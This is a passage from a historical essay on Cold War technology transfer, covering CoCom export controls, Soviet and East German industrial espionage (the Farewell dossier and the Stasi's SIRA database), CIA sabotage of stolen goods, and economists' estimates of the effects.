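Allied cooperation was another weakness. The laws of some CoCom members let them control products but not technical data. The United States was also a minor supplier, with high-technology exports to the Soviet Union of $183 million in 1979, about a tenth of what the Soviets spent on advanced machinery from West Germany, France and Japan combined. Bucy's group proposed giving neutral countries only what Washington would give the communist bloc directly, so that technology could not reach the bloc through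 them. Levin and colleagues point out that this would have put every country outside CoCom under essentially the same controls as the Soviet Union.

### What the chemical industry learned

The task force acknowledged that even the best channel works only if the buyer has a clear goal, competent people and adequate supporting industry. It believed the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all three. The Soviet chemical industry is a good test of this belief because it imported complete plants on a huge scale.

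The economist Philip Hanson studied Soviet imports of Western chemical technology from 1958 to 1978. Gustafson, who draws on his work, reports that the Soviets began with almost no industrial experience of the newer plastics and synthetic fibres. By the end of the 1970s, Western equipment produced between two-thirds and all of their polyethylene, polypropylene, polyester fibre and acrylic fibre. Hanson argued that the Soviets had not meant to depend on imports for so long, but their purchases of chemical equipment from the developed West rose from 84 million roubles in 1970 to 1.3 billion in 1978.

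The imports raised output but did much less to improve the industry's ability to design new plants, even though the country was training far more chemists and opening new research institutes. In 1974 Soviet and East German engineers completed a plant in Byelorussia that made polyethylene under high pressure. The plant won a State Prize, but Western firms were soon making polyethylene more productively under low pressure.

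Soviet truck makers did better. They designed the Kama River truck themselves, hired an American firm to design three of the plant's four foundries, and kept a rotating team of 70 engineers in the United States to oversee the work. They already knew how to build trucks, so they could combine foreign methods with their own. Gustafson concluded that more skilled industries gain more from foreign technology and are harder to stop.

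This comparison suggests that Bucy's ranking left out much of what matters, since one buyer can learn a great deal from a turnkey factory and another very little. It can't confirm Gustafson's suspicion that imports held Soviet chemistry back, because the Soviets bought plants when the industry was already weak, and it might have been weaker without them.

### Were Western machines more productive?

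In the mid-1970s the economists Donald Green and Herbert Levine tried to measure the benefit of imported machinery for the whole Soviet economy. Using a large computer model, they concluded that Western equipment contributed disproportionately to growth. Weitzman (1979), in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, took basically the same data, for 1960 to 1975, and disagreed. His main equation was:

Output = F(time, domestic capital + *w* × Western capital, labour)

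F is a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs used, and time stands for general technical progress. The weight *w* is the number of roubles' worth of domestic machinery needed to match one rouble's worth of Western machinery. If *w* is 1, the two are equally productive. Weitzman estimated *w* with four versions of the formula. One of them gave these results:

| Sector | Best estimate of *w* | 95% confidence interval |
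|---|---|---|
| All industry | −5.7 | −28 to 24 |
| Chemicals | 4.9 | −1 to 27 |
| Petroleum | 40 | −3 to 1,000 |
| Machine building | 1.0 | −10 to 26 |

Weitzman stopped calculating at 1,000, so the true upper limit for petroleum may be higher. A negative *w* would mean that installing Western machines reduced output on average, which is hardly believable. Only one of his sixteen estimates differed significantly from 1. That estimate, for chemicals, came from a version of the formula in which extra capital of any kind lowered output. Weitzman concluded that there was no evidence in the data that Western machinery was either more or less productive.

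His figures also show why the data could not settle the question. Western machinery was 1.7% to 2.0% of Soviet industrial capital in every year. If it had been twice as productive as domestic machinery, the effective capital stock would have been 1.7% larger in 1960 and 1.9% larger in 1975. That would have changed the stock's growth over the whole period by less than 0.2%, far too little to detect in fifteen annual growth rates. In chemicals the Western share was higher, and all four best estimates of *w* were above 1, as Green and Levine would have expected, but the intervals were still very wide.

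Weitzman also called the series for Western capital, which researchers had built from trade statistics, easily the most controversial in his study. The method would miss some of the learning that worried Bucy. If Soviet engineers studied an imported plant and then built better ones themselves, the gain would appear under domestic capital or technical progress. Weitzman's result is therefore weak evidence that imports did not matter, though it does give good reason to doubt Green and Levine's confidence.

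Comparing individual factories is more promising. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2023) tracks more than four decades of performance at plants that the Soviet Union helped China build in the 1950s. The plants differed in the machinery and training they eventually received, and the training permanently improved the quantity and quality of their output. This supports Bucy's emphasis on teaching but fits less well with Gustafson's rule, because Chinese industry in the 1950s had little skill to build on.

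### A lead of two to five years

Maurice Mountain directed the Defense Department's export control effort and sat on Bucy's task force. Lind and Mastanduno report his 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain was judging a policy he helped run, and his estimate does not separate the effect of the controls from other causes of the lead. The trouble with the Ryad computers' circuits suggests that Soviet factories would have struggled to make good chips even without an embargo.

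Soon afterwards the CIA reported that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits, and blamed weak enforcement. If it was right, better enforcement might have preserved more of the lead. Levin and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect of controls. They note that the technology gap did not close when Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, and they attribute the gap mainly to Soviet failings. But the 1970s were an imperfect test of looser controls, because CoCom still restricted sales of chipmaking equipment.

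Other estimates measure different things. A National Academy of Sciences committee later put the general Western lead at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The same article cites Defense Department studies finding that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology that export controls denied it. This cost estimate can't be converted into years of delay.

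Mountain's figure is most useful as a rough upper limit on the effect of controls. If the whole American lead in electronics was no more than five years in 1978, controls probably accounted for only part of it. Hanson, who knew the Soviet side far better than most, said only that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development.

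## State-run technology collection and the Western response, 1970–1991

In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, created Directorate T to collect science and technology from the West. Détente made this easier because, from 1972, Soviet specialists toured American firms and laboratories under new cooperation agreements. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another delegation got visas to see a small maker of liquid-crystal watches on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to its itinerary. The request was legal, and it left the Defense Department no time to object.

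These stories come from *Duping the Soviets* by Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy in the White House under Nixon and Reagan. He helped plan the American response, so he knew the subject well and had a stake in the outcome. In the 1970s he and a few colleagues suspected an organised Soviet programme, but they had only anecdotes until a KGB officer supplied the proof.

### The Farewell documents

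Colonel Vladimir Vetrov was a 53-year-old engineer who evaluated the material that Directorate T collected. In 1981 he offered to spy for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He may have chosen France because he had a contact there. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that a Frenchman linked to the counterespionage service had once helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris.

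Vetrov photographed about 4,000 KGB documents on the programme's goals, successes and unmet requests. He also exposed more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's operating arm, at ten KGB stations in the West, and provided more than 100 leads on people those officers had recruited. President François Mitterrand told Reagan about him at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981. The CIA had the files by August, according to the National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013).

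In early 1982 Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park, in circumstances that remain unclear. Investigators of the killing discovered his spying, and the Soviets executed him in 1983.

### How the collection system worked

Much of the Farewell material became public in a white paper, the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Directorate T was one part of a larger system under the VPK, the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, whose members included the heads of the main defence ministries. The system worked as a cycle:

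1. Design bureaus in 12 industrial ministries asked for particular Western machines, weapons or documents.
2. The VPK approved the requests, ranked them, set a spending limit for each and assigned it to one or more collectors. It kept a fund of about half a billion roubles a year for the purpose.
3. The collectors went to work. They were the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the foreign trade ministry, the Academy of Sciences, two state committees and the East European intelligence services.
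4. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed what arrived and monitored how well industry absorbed it.
5. The ministries reported what they had gained, and the VPK compiled an annual report for the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee.

Soviet ministries requested specific items. In the mid-1970s the radio ministry wanted documents on three models of IBM's System/370, which the Ryad designers were following. Three ministries jointly asked for components for a cruise missile's computer memory, and the VPK gave the request top priority and a spending limit of 170,000 roubles. The VPK also allowed 4.5 million roubles for an American machine that tested memory chips. The Soviets got the tester and copied its design, which saved them several hundred man-years of work.

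The KGB's Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad and expected all of them to collect technology. It met ten times as many of the communications equipment ministry's requests as the KGB did. Polish, Czechoslovak and East German officers often found collection easier than Soviet officers did, because Westerners thought them less of a threat. Polish intelligence recruited William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft in California. According to the Pentagon, the documents he provided advanced Soviet technology by about five years.

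### What the system collected

The 1985 white paper gives these totals:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests fully met, 1976–80 | Over 3,500 |
| Hardware collected, 1976–80 | Over 30,000 pieces, about half of them used |
| Technical documents collected, 1976–80 | Over 400,000, about a fifth of them used |
| Research costs saved, 1976–80 | 1.4 billion roubles |
| Military research projects helped each year, early 1980s | Over 5,000 |

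About 90% of the documents were unclassified, and no more than a fifth of those were subject to company secrecy or export controls. Anyone could therefore legally read roughly three-quarters of the documents. NASA reports were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and a Commerce Department database contained papers on the Sidewinder missile and the B-52 bomber. The VPK also identified in advance at least 35 scientific conferences worth attending.

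The most useful material was harder to get. Intelligence services supplied about 90% of the items the Soviets judged most significant, and Western governments had some control over about 70% of those items. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) likewise attributed the "overwhelming share" of militarily significant acquisitions to spying and illegal trade. Even so, a defector from one East European service said the service seldom needed to recruit American scientists because they were so talkative.

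Western material helped Soviet projects in several ways. Each year it raised the technical level of several thousand projects already under way. It led the Soviets to start several hundred new projects, and to change their approach in only about a hundred. In more than a thousand, it let them skip or shorten a stage of research, sometimes saving two or three years. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them five years on a new radar. Yet the Pentagon concluded that the Soviets still took about as long as before to field an advanced weapon. Most of the benefit apparently went into making weapons better rather than fielding them sooner.

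### Who produced the figures

The white paper named no author, but the CIA probably wrote it. In a covering letter, released as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), the agency's deputy director for intelligence told a sympathetic writer that he might "find the graphics and style familiar". The Pentagon sent thousands of copies of the paper to defence contractors and foreign governments as part of its campaign for tighter controls.

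The underlying numbers came from the VPK, which had not compiled them to impress Americans. But collectors wanted credit for what they brought in, and managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important. The Pentagon acknowledged this but still considered the savings figures conservative because they left out capital costs and counted each saving for only one year. The counts of requests and documents are probably more reliable than the rouble values, which depend on guesses about what the research would have cost without the documents.

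The savings were also smaller than other American claims implied. *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984) reported estimates, described to Congress as conservative, that Western technology had saved the Soviets far more than $100 billion in military research and development. The white paper put the 1980 savings at about $640 million. At that rate, saving $100 billion would have taken more than 150 years. The white paper covered only some acquisitions, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

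It is also unclear how often the collectors succeeded. Weiss thought that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests, while the US Department of Defense reported that the whole system met about a third each year. Unmet requests stayed on the list, so both figures could be right if Weiss was counting over several years. The Pentagon took the low annual rate as a sign that Western security was working, though some requests may have failed for other reasons, such as cost. Because Vetrov was arrested, the figures for the years after 1981 must come from other sources or from projections.

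### Chip factories and the shrinking lead

The VPK mostly wanted single examples to study. A second programme, run by the foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services, bought machines in quantity for Soviet production lines. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of it legally.

Much of the illegal trade went through independent dealers. Richard Mueller, a West German, once had more than 75 firms in Europe and the United States. He met his Soviet customers in Moscow, where Western police could not watch him, and the Soviets paid by letter of credit. The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* links the growth of KGB front companies to the looser embargo rules of the 1970s.

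The Pentagon credited this equipment with most of the progress in Soviet microelectronics. It estimated that the Western lead had fallen by about half, from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985.

Other estimates give good reason to doubt the size of this change. In 1984 Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who campaigned for stricter controls, told Congress the lead had fallen from the same 10–12 years to 3–5, but he dated the starting point to the mid-1960s. Mountain, his predecessor in export control, had put the lead in electronics at only two to five years in 1978. Looking back in 1994, the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev, who had advised Mikhail Gorbachev, put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. Some may have been comparing the best chips each side could make, and others the chips it mass-produced. The equipment surely improved Soviet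 chips, but the estimates are too inconsistent to show how many years the Soviets gained.

A secret American intelligence estimate, reproduced in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall, and five to 15 years behind the United States in computing. But the Soviets put new computer technology into their weapons an average of six years sooner than the Americans did, which made up for part of the lag on the battlefield.

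The Soviet files behind the white paper suggested that equipment was more immediately useful to the Soviets than know-how. The Pentagon therefore argued that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting design skills, whereas Bucy's task force had wanted looser controls on products. The white paper also predicted that copying chips would take longer as the chips grew more complex, which would widen the gap again.

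### Tighter controls and expulsions

The Farewell documents made technology loss a priority in Washington. The CIA set up a technology transfer centre, and in January 1983 Reagan approved a policy directive on the Soviet Union that emphasised preventing such losses. CoCom members added selected items to their lists and put more effort into enforcement.

Before 1980 the Soviets legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the material from which factories make chips. After the West restricted sales, they continued to get it through illegal diversions, though probably at a higher price and with more trouble.

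In late 1983 and early 1984, Swedish and West German customs officers seized seven of fifteen containers of powerful American VAX computers that Mueller had bought through firms in South Africa and West Germany. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the rest reached the Soviets.

Western governments also expelled Soviet officials, including 141 from 25 countries in 1983 alone. Weiss counted about 200 intelligence officers and sources expelled or compromised as a result of Farewell, and called this a "mortal blow" to Soviet collection. But the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which drew on classified evidence, found no overall change in the Soviet bloc's collection effort in the late 1980s. Weiss may have been right about Line X in Europe, but the Soviets had many other collectors and dealers.

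The National Academies panel found that countries outside CoCom were still a serious weakness. Many had little money for enforcement, imposed trivial penalties and did not regard the Soviet Union as a threat. Some could also make advanced goods themselves. Even before CoCom lifted its controls on most personal computers in 1990, the Soviets could legally buy ones made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea.

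The embargo seems to have worked better against the largest computers. Nixon had banned their export to communist countries in March 1974, after a study led by Weiss recommended it. According to Weiss, Line X never obtained a supercomputer design, and Soviet engineers could not build a supercomputer on their own. Weiss was judging his own policy, and weak Soviet chips must also have held the engineers back. Still, few such machines existed, so governments could monitor them much more easily than silicon or personal computers.

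### Goods designed to fail

The CIA learned from Vetrov's list of unmet requests what the Soviets would try to steal next. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the United States let Line X obtain altered versions of those items, which would look genuine on arrival but fail later. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan was enthusiastic.

According to Weiss, altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon contributed misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004) adds that the chips could pass acceptance tests before failing sporadically in use.

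The FBI reportedly ran a similar scheme, Operation Intering, in the early 1980s. An Austrian-born entrepreneur in Silicon Valley worked with FBI agent Rick Smith to sell the Soviet bloc millions of dollars' worth of sabotaged equipment, according to a Politico investigation summarised in Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR*. Pastor points out in *The Secret of the Sabotaged Chips* that the story depends on former FBI and CIA agents who say they took part.

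It is fairly well established that the government supplied flawed goods, since Weiss described the programme in the CIA's own journal and Aviation Week had also reported it. It is much less certain how much harm the goods did. According to Nextgov, officials wrote no memoranda about the project for fear of leaks. Weiss also claimed, citing a conversation with a NASA administrator, that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected. The Pentagon, however, believed in 1985 that NASA documents had saved the Soviet designers years of work.

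Weiss thought the programme would succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. Copying from distrusted material takes extra work, as Kurchatov's physicists had found when they rechecked the stolen atomic data. But Weiss also wrote that the Soviets never detected the programme. If that is true, they had no new reason for distrust, and the only benefit was the damage caused by the flawed goods themselves.

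### The Siberian pipeline story

The most famous claim about the programme is probably false. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had advised Reagan, wrote that American intelligence tampered with a Canadian company's pipeline-control software before the KGB stole it. According to Reed, the software ran normally for a while, then set pumps and valves to create more pressure than the pipeline's welds could bear, causing a colossal explosion in Siberia in 1982 that American satellites detected.

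The National Security Archive, which retold the story, acknowledged that it had found no primary source or US government document to support it. In his own account, Weiss describes flawed turbines on a pipeline but mentions no doctored software or explosion, although he might have left out details that were still secret. The timing is also tight. Reagan approved the programme in early 1982, and the National Security Archive places the blast around Halloween, which left less than ten months to alter the software, let the KGB steal it, and have Soviet engineers install and run it.

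In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, a former regional KGB chief named Pchelintsev says he knew of only one gas explosion in the area that year. It cut off the city of Chelyabinsk for a day while workers repaired the damage, and it did not involve the export pipeline to Western Europe. A KGB veteran had reason to deny an embarrassing attack. But the Australian publication Inside Story, discussing Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, reports that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the alleged attack either. Technology experts also doubted that anyone could have hidden sabotage code in the simple software of 1982. The story more likely began with an ordinary pipe failure caused by thawing ground.

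### Toshiba, Kongsberg and quieter submarines

In late 1983 and early 1984, the Soviet Union acquired several nine-axis milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of CoCom's rules. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied software for milling complex shapes and the numerical controls that guided the cutting tools. Each axis is a direction in which the tool or the workpiece can move, so a machine with many axes can accurately follow the curve of a large propeller blade. A smoother, better-shaped blade makes less noise for enemy sonar to pick up.

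The National Academies panel reported that the Soviets used the machines to mass-produce quiet propellers, which made their submarines and surface ships substantially harder for the United States to detect and track. The panel thought this might have been the most damaging illegal sale of the 1980s, but it published no noise measurements.

The Soviets were working on quieter submarines before the machines arrived. In the late 1970s they acquired Western narrow-band analyzers for that purpose, according to the Pentagon's white paper. These instruments separate a vessel's noise into its frequencies, so engineers can trace each sound to the pump or gear that makes it. John Walker, an American who sold the Soviets secrets about US Navy operations for nearly two decades until 1985, may also have told them how well the Americans could hear their submarines. This evidence doesn't show how much the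 Soviets had reduced noise by 1983, but it suggests that the propellers were only part of any later improvement.

The machines are still a good example of the "keystone" equipment that worried Bucy's task force. The Soviet Union built its own submarines and presumably knew what a quiet propeller should look like, and a few imported machines may have removed the bottleneck in making such propellers. Congress responded in 1988 with a law that barred companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years.

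### The 1991 review

The National Academies panel compared two Defense Department assessments of 20 areas of military technology and concluded that Soviet collection had not reduced the West's technological lead.

| | 1986 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| United States ahead | 13 | 15 |
| Equal | 7 | 3 |
| Soviet Union ahead | 0 | 2 |

The panel saw an overall increase in the American advantage, but the two lists differ. The 1990 list left out nuclear warheads, where the countries had been equal. It also split materials into two areas and redefined power sources. Among the areas defined in roughly the same way on both lists, the United States moved ahead in aerodynamics and the Soviet Union in conventional warheads. The comparison therefore suggests little change in either direction.

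The intelligence agencies had predicted in their secret estimate that the five-year gap would narrow further, but by 1990 the panel put the Soviet Union at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies. It noted that many Soviet weapons in service were effective anyway. It also admitted that the effect of Western technology on those weapons was hard to judge, because nothing comparable to the Farewell documents had become public since. East German records later provided some of the missing evidence.

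The collection may have helped the Soviet Union even though its lag held steady. The Pentagon argued in 1985 that the Soviets would fall further behind if they relied less on Western technology, and the intelligence agencies thought that the habit of copying kept them dependent on it. On this view, the Soviet Union was collecting tens of thousands of documents a year mainly to keep the lag from growing.

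## What archives and later studies showed, 1991–2021

The Pentagon published the Farewell documents mostly as totals, and the documents covered Soviet collection only until 1981. East German records are far more detailed. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, East Germany's ministry for state security, logged technical information from the West in a database called SIRA, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 only by luck. The Stasi's archives opened to the public gradually from 1992, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Seductions of Snooping*.

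In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used SIRA to estimate that, without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Their 2017 working paper of the same title described the data and method and gave a smaller estimate.

### The Stasi's informants

SIRA lists 189,725 items that 2,968 informants delivered between 1968 and 1989. Most were engineers or science graduates in mid-level jobs at Western companies. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied 5,344.

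Stasi evaluators tagged each item with keywords, such as "metallurgy" or "IBM". In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industrial sectors. This placed 151,627 items in at least one sector. About two-thirds of those items concerned computers and electronics.

They then compared each sector with its West German counterpart. Their measure was total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In 1989 West German industry was on average 2.9 times as productive as East German industry. Their main equation was, in simplified form:

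Change in gap over the next 3 years = *ρ* × espionage + *η* × patent gap − *θ* × starting gap + sector effect + year effect + error

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. Espionage is the number of items received in the previous three years per million euros of the sector's output. Patent applications stand in for each country's own research. Sector effects remove lasting differences between industries, and year effects remove anything that affected all industries at once. If espionage helped East Germany catch up, *ρ* should be negative.

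The best estimate of *ρ* was −0.049, with a standard error of 0.013. The standard deviation of espionage across sectors and years was 1.4 items per million euros, and an increase of that size narrowed the gap in log productivity by about 0.07. In a sector where the West was 2.9 times as productive, that would have reduced the ratio to 2.7.

### Could it be a coincidence?

Glitz and Meyersson checked in two ways whether the Stasi had targeted industries that East Germany already expected to do well, which could make spying appear to cause growth that it did not. They repeated the estimate using only the flow of information they would have expected from informants already active in 1970, whose positions could not reflect later plans. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped delivering, presumably often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both checks gave a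 larger effect than the original estimate.

They also tested whether the information the Stasi gathered predicted the productivity gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries. East Germany did not share that information with those countries, so it should not have predicted the gap, and in general it did not. Luxembourg was the only borderline exception.

This is much better evidence than Weitzman had for the Soviet Union, because the flow of stolen information rose and fell sharply. But 16 sectors are a small sample, and the detailed estimates are less reliable. Of the items the Stasi graded, it rated fewer than 3% "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect. Oddly, items with low grades also seemed to help, while those graded merely "valuable" made no measurable difference. It is plausible that a few items produced most of the benefit, but the grades were evidently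 a poor guide to the value of the rest.

### Who gained, and what it cost in research

Espionage helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. An item was worth about twelve times as much in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap as in the quarter with the largest, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits Gustafson's view that skilled industries gain more from foreign technology. However, Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that stolen information was worth more in sectors where the East imported especially little compared with the West, which is surprising if spying was mainly a substitute for trade. They suggest that know-how may also have been more useful to factories that had the matching foreign equipment.

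Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. By the paper's estimate, one standard deviation more espionage was associated with 0.16 fewer East German applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of 0.31. This suggests that managers who expected to receive a foreign solution put less effort into finding their own, although the relationship is statistically weaker than the one for productivity and patents are a crude measure of research. In the working paper's simulation of East Germany without espionage, additional domestic research offsets about a quarter of the lost productivity.

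Spying is "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader, Meyersson said in a news story reproduced by OODA Loop. Electronics is the clearest example. West German electronics was 4.8 times as productive as East German electronics in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989, despite East Germany's spying. The working paper estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without the spying.

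The estimated benefit for industry as a whole depends heavily on the version of the study. The 2017 simulation implies that without espionage the West would have been about 3.1 times as productive as the East in 1989, instead of 2.9 times. Applying the published article's 13.3% to the same 2.9 ratio gives about 3.3. By either estimate, espionage closed only a small part of the gap.

The espionage may still have been a bargain. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports an estimated benefit of roughly 10 billion euros a year. The last head of the foreign intelligence service testified that its annual operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks (DM). That budget can't have covered everything, since a single purchase of chip technology from Japan cost DM 25 million. Factories also had to spend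 far more to make use of what they received.

### The one-megabit chip

*On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin, reports that in 1977 the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party learned that the country was up to nine years behind the leaders in microelectronics. The leadership responded by spying and by investing billions of marks. On 11 February 1986 the Politburo decided to develop a memory chip that could store one megabit, or about 35 typewritten pages.

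The technology East Germany is known to have bought was for the previous generation of chip. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) reconstructs the deal from the Stasi file of Gerhardt Ronneberger, who ran a state company trading in electronics and spied for the Stasi. In 1985 Ronneberger agreed to pay Toshiba DM 25 million for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit chips. Toshiba was an excellent supplier and even provided customer service. When the scandal over its submarine-propeller machines broke two years later, Toshiba offered to return 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence. Ronneberger copied the chip templates so that East Germany could keep the originals, then broke the copies and dissolved them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched.

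In November 1986, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena ordered "documents and samples" for the megabit chip from the Stasi, which already had a branch office on the company's premises. According to SIRA, a source called Zelter delivered manufacturing information in May 1988 and a memory chip in June, and another, Joker, obtained the megabit technology on 3 September. Nine days later, Zeiss presented its own megabit chip, the U61000, to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. If those dates are right, Joker's material came too late to have helped with the chip Honecker was shown, and Zelter's could have helped only at the end of the work on it.

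East German engineers still had to do much of the work themselves. Jungle World, a German weekly, reports that the Siemens and Toshiba designs soon proved unusable because they did not suit East German factories. Zeiss and a Dresden company also built their own electron-beam writers, etching machines and coating equipment, which the embargo made hard to import. Producing working samples in under three years was a considerable achievement.

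The Dresden research centre made the U61000 only in small quantities, at a unit cost that Marotz puts at about 100 times that of the Western equivalent. Toshiba had been mass-producing its own version for two years and was developing a four-megabit chip. East Germany was about two years behind in making samples, but it never caught up in supplying its factories with chips they could use.

Production of the 256-kilobit chip shows the trouble more clearly, since in that case East Germany had the equipment, the designs and Toshiba's help.

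| 256-kilobit chip | East German marks |
|---|---|
| Cost to make in East Germany | Over 566 |
| Subsidised price to East German factories | 17 |
| Price in Western Europe | 18 to 54 |

Each chip therefore cost at least ten times as much as a Western one, even excluding hidden subsidies. Zatlin blames the difficulty of keeping production rooms sterile and bottlenecks in central planning. He reports that the country spent the equivalent of DM 14 billion on microelectronics in all.

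Some officials had stopped believing in the economic case well before then. In July 1985 Ronneberger and a colleague negotiated to buy 50,000 simpler chips from a South Korean manufacturer for about half what they cost to make in East Germany. The manufacturer agreed to print an East German maker's name on them. During the talks the colleague let slip that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo".

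The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent years in the Stasi files, judged East Germany's technical espionage a failure because science needs openness and the Stasi imposed secrecy. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success. They measured its effects across all of industry, and espionage probably returned the least for the money in the chip programme. A stolen chemical process could improve a plant that already worked, but a memory chip needed a new, very clean factory, and by the time the factory was running, the world price of the chips had collapsed.

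### Did CoCom work?

Later opinions of the embargo differ widely. Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits export controls with a "critical role" in the Western victory. His evidence is mainly that Russia still looked like the America of the early 1950s when the Berlin Wall fell. But central planning could have produced the same result, and he acknowledges that the communist countries largely chose to cut themselves off from Western trade.

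Hanson concluded more cautiously that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development. The CIA was more doubtful. James Noren, a former CIA economist, recalled in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about export controls, because Washington often failed to bring its allies along and the Soviets could usually find a substitute within their own bloc. Merton quotes Noren in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* and also cites a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one but said export controls were only "possibly" a reason. The agency put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. A year earlier, the Pentagon had estimated a much smaller gap, so the government did not even agree on how large the gap was.

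There is plenty of evidence that the Soviet economy wasted technology it did get. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand on tracing paper. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that the embargo had an effect is how hard Moscow lobbied against it. The lobbying suggests that the controls hurt or at least annoyed the Soviet government, but a government may also lobby against a restriction because it is humiliating, or to divide its opponents.

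Seeing what a planned economy did with free access to Western technology would help separate the effects of the embargo from those of economic failure. The few examples are partial and suggest different answers. The Polish Ryad computer with American chips was far more compact than its Soviet counterpart, which suggests that restricting components did damage. East Germans bought a complete chip process from Toshiba but still could not make the chips at a reasonable cost, which suggests that lifting the embargo on production technology would have achieved less than the embargo's critics or supporters imagined.

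These results are compatible. A planned economy could use a good component almost as well as anyone else, but it struggled to run a process that depended on hundreds of reliable suppliers. An embargo on finished chips was effective partly because the bloc was bad at making its own. Assigning percentages of the lag to the embargo and to Soviet inefficiency makes little sense, since a healthier economy would have been less vulnerable to the same embargo. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to inefficiency, which is surely right for the civilian economy. For weapons, which needed fewer chips and got the best ones, the embargo may have mattered relatively more, as Hanson thought.

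The archives provide one direct measure of what CoCom cost its targets. Ronneberger paid 30% to 80% more than the market price for embargoed goods. That markup leaves out failed deals, seized shipments and lost time, but for goods that smugglers could find, the embargo worked more like a steep tariff than a ban.

### Have weapons become too complex to copy?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that rising powers have largely lost the "advantage of backwardness" in advanced weapons. International relations scholars used to assume that rising powers had this advantage because they could use research that the leader had already paid for. According to Gilli and Gilli, the Soviet Union could copy a bomber in the 1940s, but weapons have since become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money.

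Complexity makes copying harder because the parts must work together. Suppose a machine fails if any one of its parts fails, and each part works 99.99% of the time. A machine with 1,000 parts works about 90% of the time, one with 10,000 parts works about 37% of the time, and one with 100,000 parts almost never works. To make the larger machines reliable, a manufacturer has to improve every part, or find out which parts matter most and design the machine to keep working when the others fail. Either approach requires specialised suppliers and years of testing. The B-29 had no software, while Lockheed Martin says its F-35 fighter runs on more than eight million lines of code.

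Making such a system work also takes tacit knowledge, such as why engineers rejected an earlier version or how they tracked down a fault that appeared only in flight. The Gillis claim that there is now far more of this knowledge than in earlier decades, and that it is spread among thousands of people who each know a small part of it.

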